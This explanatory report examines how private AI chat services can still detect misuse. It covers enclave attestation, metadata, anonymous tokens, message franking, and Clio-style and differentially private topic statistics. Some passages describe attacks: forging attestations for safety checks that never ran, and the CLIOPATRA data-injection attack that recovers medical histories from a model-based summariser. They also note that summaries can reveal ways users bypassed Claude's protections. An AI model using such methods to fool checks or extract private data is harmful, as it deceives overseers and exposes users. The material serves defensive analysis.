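Tetali, of OpenAI, argues that safety and privacy aren't necessarily a trade-off. He says technical controls can give stronger guarantees than company policy alone, and that outsiders can audit them. This is a good argument about verification, because the public can't confirm who reads conversations or which classifiers run at an ordinary provider, whereas an attested system could in principle provide evidence of both. But such a system might still catch less misuse, because proof that a classifier ran doesn't replace a human reviewer who would have noticed what it missed.

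### If the hardware fails

All of this evidence depends on the enclave hardware, and researchers with physical access to machines have used cheap equipment to break the protections of several manufacturers' enclaves.

Someone with access to the data centre might be able to read users' conversations despite a valid attestation, and someone with a stolen signing key could produce an attestation for a safety check that never ran. The provider is in the best position to do either, because it usually owns the machines or controls who can touch them. An enclave therefore protects better against a curious employee or a remote intruder than against a company determined to cheat.

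Providers can make such attacks harder. Meta keeps a log of machines, and Apple keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in its system. Apple also requires attestations that rely on at least two independent manufacturers for the components that could do the most damage. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that the move to Google's data centres still increased the number of companies whose hardware and software users must trust.

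Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which result to believe. A forger would then have to break every kind of enclave to fool everyone, which strengthens the evidence for the safety promise. However, the secret model and test questions are less secure, because each enclave holds a copy and an attacker has to break only one to get them.

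## How much can be detected without reading any content?

A provider that can't read conversations can still use what it knows about the accounts behind them, take reports from people who saw a harmful message, and collect statistics about its users' overall behavior. Pfefferkorn (2022) studied the first two methods in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* and calls them "content-oblivious" because they work even if the provider can't open messages at will. User reports qualify because the provider sees the text only when someone chooses to share it.

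Between April and June 2021, Pfefferkorn sent a survey to 58 people at more than 50 organisations and analysed 13 responses from 11 of the organisations. Their services ranged from Lobste.rs, a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users, to WhatsApp, with about two billion. They also included Facebook Messenger and Instagram's messages, and several companies stayed anonymous. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its results apply only indirectly to AI.

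### Accounts, payments and timing

Nine of the 13 respondents said their service used metadata, meaning information about a message or user other than the message's content. All nine looked at internet addresses, usernames and how often an account did something, and eight also looked at the account's age and earlier complaints about it. All nine used metadata to find spam and bots, but only two used it to find hate speech and one to find self-harm. That is unsurprising, since timing can reveal a program that sends a thousand messages an hour but not whether a message is cruel.

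An AI provider may have a user's payment card details, phone number or identity document on file. If a dozen new accounts sent four hundred invoice emails in one night, the provider could notice, without reading the emails, that all twelve accounts were opened on the same afternoon, paid for with the same card and used in the same hour. One person is probably running the accounts with a program, but that person might be a bookkeeper sending real invoices for twelve clients.

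Several services in the survey use metadata to choose accounts for a human moderator to review. A provider of private chats can choose accounts this way but can't read the chats to review them. For example, the fake dating apps built on Claude sent roughly two messages a second around the clock, but a popular, legitimate companion app could send as many, so a provider couldn't distinguish the two by message volume alone.

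Account data is better at showing that someone has taken over an account. If a furniture shop has used its API key from one city during opening hours for a year, and the key is suddenly used from four countries at three in the morning, the provider can suspend it without reading the requests. A thief can avoid detection by copying the shop's hours and location.

### When the provider doesn't know who is asking

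Scheffler and Mayer note that in most encrypted messaging, the provider still knows who is writing to whom. Some private AI services hide account data too. Meta's Incognito Chat uses a relay and anonymous credentials, so Meta can't tell whether two requests came from the same person.

Anonymous tokens give the provider back some control. For example, the provider could issue each account 50 tokens a day and require one for every request. Blind signatures let it recognise a token as genuine without knowing which account received it. In a toy version, numbers wrap round at 33. The provider signs a number by raising it to the secret power 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the public power 3.

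1. The phone picks a serial number, 5, and a mask, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which wraps round to 7, and sends the 7 from the user's account.
2. The provider checks that the account has tokens left. It raises 7 to the power 7, which wraps round to 28, and sends that back.
3. The phone divides 28 by the mask and gets 14, which is the provider's signature on 5.
4. Later, the phone sends a request anonymously with the numbers 5 and 14. The provider computes 14³, which wraps round to 5, so the token is genuine. It marks 5 as used.

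The provider saw 7 and 28 when it issued the token, and 5 and 14 when the phone spent it. It can't connect the two pairs, because a phone using serial number 2 and mask 26 would also have sent 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so nobody can work out the secret power.

These tokens limit how much an account can do, but they don't let the provider bar someone. If a request with token 5 breaks the rules, the provider can't tell whose other 49 tokens to cancel. Cryptographers have designed credentials that let a provider bar someone without learning who they are. The phone uses one secret key to make a different-looking ticket for each session. After a bad session, the provider puts that session's ticket on a blocklist. To start a new session, a phone has to prove, without revealing its key, that it made none of the tickets on the list. The offender's phone can't prove this,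 so it can't start another session.

This could let a private service block a user across sessions. But the service still needs a way to identify bad sessions. If a classifier in the enclave does this, the provider receives a safety signal derived from the content. A banned user could also enrol again under another identity, so the ban would be only as effective as the identity check.

### Proving what somebody sent

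When a user reports an encrypted message, the service needs to verify that the report is genuine. Many encrypted messengers are designed to make this hard. Scheffler and Mayer explain that Signal's encryption is deniable, so nobody, including the recipient, can prove cryptographically who sent a message. Deniability protects people whose messages leak, but it would also let a malicious user invent a message and report it.

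Message franking solves this problem. Suppose a fraudster sends a pensioner a false invoice:

1. The fraudster's app makes a commitment to the message, like the sealed envelopes used for hidden updates in federated learning. It puts the key that opens the commitment inside the encrypted message.
2. The service can't open the commitment, but it adds a stamp that only it can produce. The stamp covers the commitment, the sender, the recipient and the time.
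3. The pensioner's app decrypts the message and checks it against the commitment. If they don't match, the app rejects the message, so the fraudster can't send one that is impossible to report.
4. If the pensioner reports the invoice, the app sends the service the message, the opening key and the stamp. The service can then confirm who sent it.

The service learns nothing about messages that nobody reports. Only the service can check its stamps, so nobody else can use them to verify a leaked message.

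### Which methods do services find useful?

Pfefferkorn asked respondents whether automated content scanning, metadata or user reports was most useful for detecting each of twelve kinds of abuse. The table shows how many chose each method. The rows don't add up to 13 because some respondents didn't know or didn't answer.

| Kind of abuse | Content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
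| Child sexual abuse images | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Other child sexual exploitation, such as grooming | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| False information | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Copyright and similar violations | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Adult pornography | 2 | 1 | 4 |

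Content scanning was the clear first choice only for detecting child abuse images. Among the nine respondents whose services scanned content, it also ranked first for phishing and malware, and for other child sexual exploitation. Pfefferkorn concludes that encryption would harm detection most in these three areas and probably much less elsewhere. In an article for Brookings, she argues that lawmakers shouldn't base rules for every kind of abuse on what works against child abuse images.

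The survey is too small to be conclusive. Most respondents came through the professional contacts of Pfefferkorn and her supervisor, and the questions didn't define "most useful". Three of the 13 respondents represented sites with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of users, and they strongly favoured reports. For bots, they cast three of the four votes for reports, while the large services preferred metadata. Scanning has also improved since 2021, because language models can use context that older filters missed.

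User reports are also error-prone. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10 per cent of the reports were worth acting on.

### Nobody else in the room

User reports did best against harassment and hate speech, which often have a target who reads the message and objects. In a chat with an AI model, the user is often the only person present, so nobody reports deliberate misuse such as the fifty fake reviews.

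Victims can complain later, but seldom to the company that runs the model. A ransom note doesn't show which model helped write it. People deceived by the dating apps could have complained to the app stores, but most couldn't have known that Claude was involved.

Users do have a reason to report a chatbot that has harmed them, and franking could make those reports more reliable. An enclave could stamp the chatbot's replies much as a messaging service stamps a franked message. Someone who received dangerous medical advice could then prove what the chatbot had said, if their phone had kept a copy. The stamp would also protect the provider against invented complaints.

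### Grouping chats by topic

The third source of information is statistics about many conversations at once. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads each chat and writes down its topic, leaving out private details.
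2. Software converts each topic into a list of numbers and groups similar ones together.
3. The system drops any group with too few chats or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still reveal something private.

In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio reconstructed the broad categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues checked its output for 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

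Clio can show where safety classifiers make mistakes. By comparing the classifiers' flags with a separate score for how worrying each conversation was, Anthropic found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Providers whose chats run in an enclave have trouble getting this information, but topic statistics could supply some of it.

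Clio also helped Anthropic find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although none of the individual chats broke the rules. Investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. But Anthropic caught them with aBersion of Clio for safety work that lacks some of the usual privacy protections. This version leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can link results to accounts, after which authorised staff can read flagged conversations.

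### How far to trust the summaries

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each through the private version. Anthropic (2026) reports that mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the chats behind a category. The appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that the system sometimes overstates safety problems. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial. A statistic about suspected fraud could therefore rise just because somebody reworded the question.

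Anthropic sends aggregate signs of rule-breaking from such studies to its Safeguards team. It withheld from the researchers some categories describing how users had bypassed Claude's protections, which suggests that aggregate summaries can reveal new evasion methods as well as familiar topics.

The privacy of these summaries is also in dispute. Testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the published results and couldn't identify any user. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical chats. An attacker who could add conversations to the data, and who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom, recovered the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the targeted chats. Anthropic considers adding conversations in this way possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. The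 experiment shows that several layers of instructions to a model don't guarantee privacy, though it doesn't show that anyone has attacked real users this way.

### Adding noise to the topics

Differential privacy can provide a privacy guarantee. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that resembles Clio but adds noise when it forms groups, counts their members and chooses keywords to describe them. A language model then writes each summary from the keywords alone.

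Liu and colleagues compared its topics with those from a simplified, non-private version of Clio. The total ε in the table is the sum of the privacy losses from each step, including choosing the keyword list. The middle column gives e^ε, the resulting limit for one conversation, which has a small chance of failing.

| Total ε | Largest change in probability | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 91% |
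| 17 | 24 million times | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 times | 27% |
| 5 | 148 times | 8% |

The guarantee is very weak at the settings that preserve most topics. At the strictest setting, the system formed only about 300 groups, compared with 3,700 at the loosest, and lost nearly all the topics. The guarantee also covers a single conversation, so it is weaker for someone who has many. Liu and colleagues blame much of the loss on their method of forming groups and think a better method might help.

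Google avoids this difficulty with Recorder, its speech transcription app for Pixel phones, by answering the simpler question of what kinds of things people record. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the method. Phones encrypt some transcripts from users who have agreed to help improve the app, and a small language model inside an enclave sorts each transcript into a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. Only the totals leave the enclave, with noise added for differential privacy (ε = 1). The code is public and, unlike that of Meta's and Apple's private AI services, has reproducible builds.

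Lagzdin and Ramage say that the guarantee protects each user, but the technical paper *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) says that it currently protects each upload from a device. If someone's phone sent ten transcripts, the combined ε could therefore be as high as 10, which gives very little protection.

### A trend without a name

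Suppose a provider used a system like Recorder's to count the topics of a million private chats. In the simplest version with ε = 1, the noise changes each total by about one on average. If requests for restaurant reviews jumped from 2,000 to 6,000 in a week, the provider would see the increase clearly. It might then search public forums for a new trick and test its classifier against whatever it found.

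If one person asked how to poison a relative, the true total for that topic would be one. The published total might be zero or three, and it could easily have been the same if that person had never written. Lagzdin and Ramage point out that even a question designed to single out one user wouldn't reveal that user. Differential privacy guarantees this protection to every user, including one who plans to poison someone.

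Even without the noise, a total of one wouldn't identify the person. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio, which adds no noise, is "not useful" for finding a single case of extreme misuse. To act on such a case, a provider needs either a classifier that can block the answer or a way to trace the case to an account.

### Which cases could these methods have caught?

The table applies the three methods to cases from the threat reports. Its entries are judgements based on the details the companies have published, on the assumption that the provider can see account data but can't read any chats.

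| Case | Account and traffic data | Reports | Topic statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies copying Claude's abilities through millions of exchanges | Probably | No | Possibly |
| Hackers using stolen API keys | Often | Yes, if the owner notices the bill | No |
| Fake dating apps | Yes, as resold access | Possibly, through the app stores | A rise in role-play, but not the fraud |
| Fake news from 29 accounts | Possibly, if the accounts shared a card or address | Possibly, from outside researchers | Probably not |
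| State-sponsored espionage | As unusually fast use, but not as spying | Unlikely | No |
| Extortion of 17 or more organisations | No published sign | Victims could report the crime, but not the model | No |
| Research proposal for a more dangerous virus | Not from the request itself | No | No |

Account data is most useful for detecting misuse that requires many requests or many accounts, or that uses someone else's account. Even then, it often points to the wrong offence, as with the dating apps, where it suggested resold access.

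The virus proposal is the hardest case for all three methods. A single request from an ordinary-looking account doesn't change the traffic, its writer won't report it, and it is too small to notice in any total. A classifier stopped it by examining the text, which could also be done inside an enclave. The same is true of a person who tells a chatbot about plans to hurt someone, except that blocking the answer may not be enough. That person probably pays with their own card and types at a normal speed. A relative might notice something wrong and call the police, but the provider would have no information to add.
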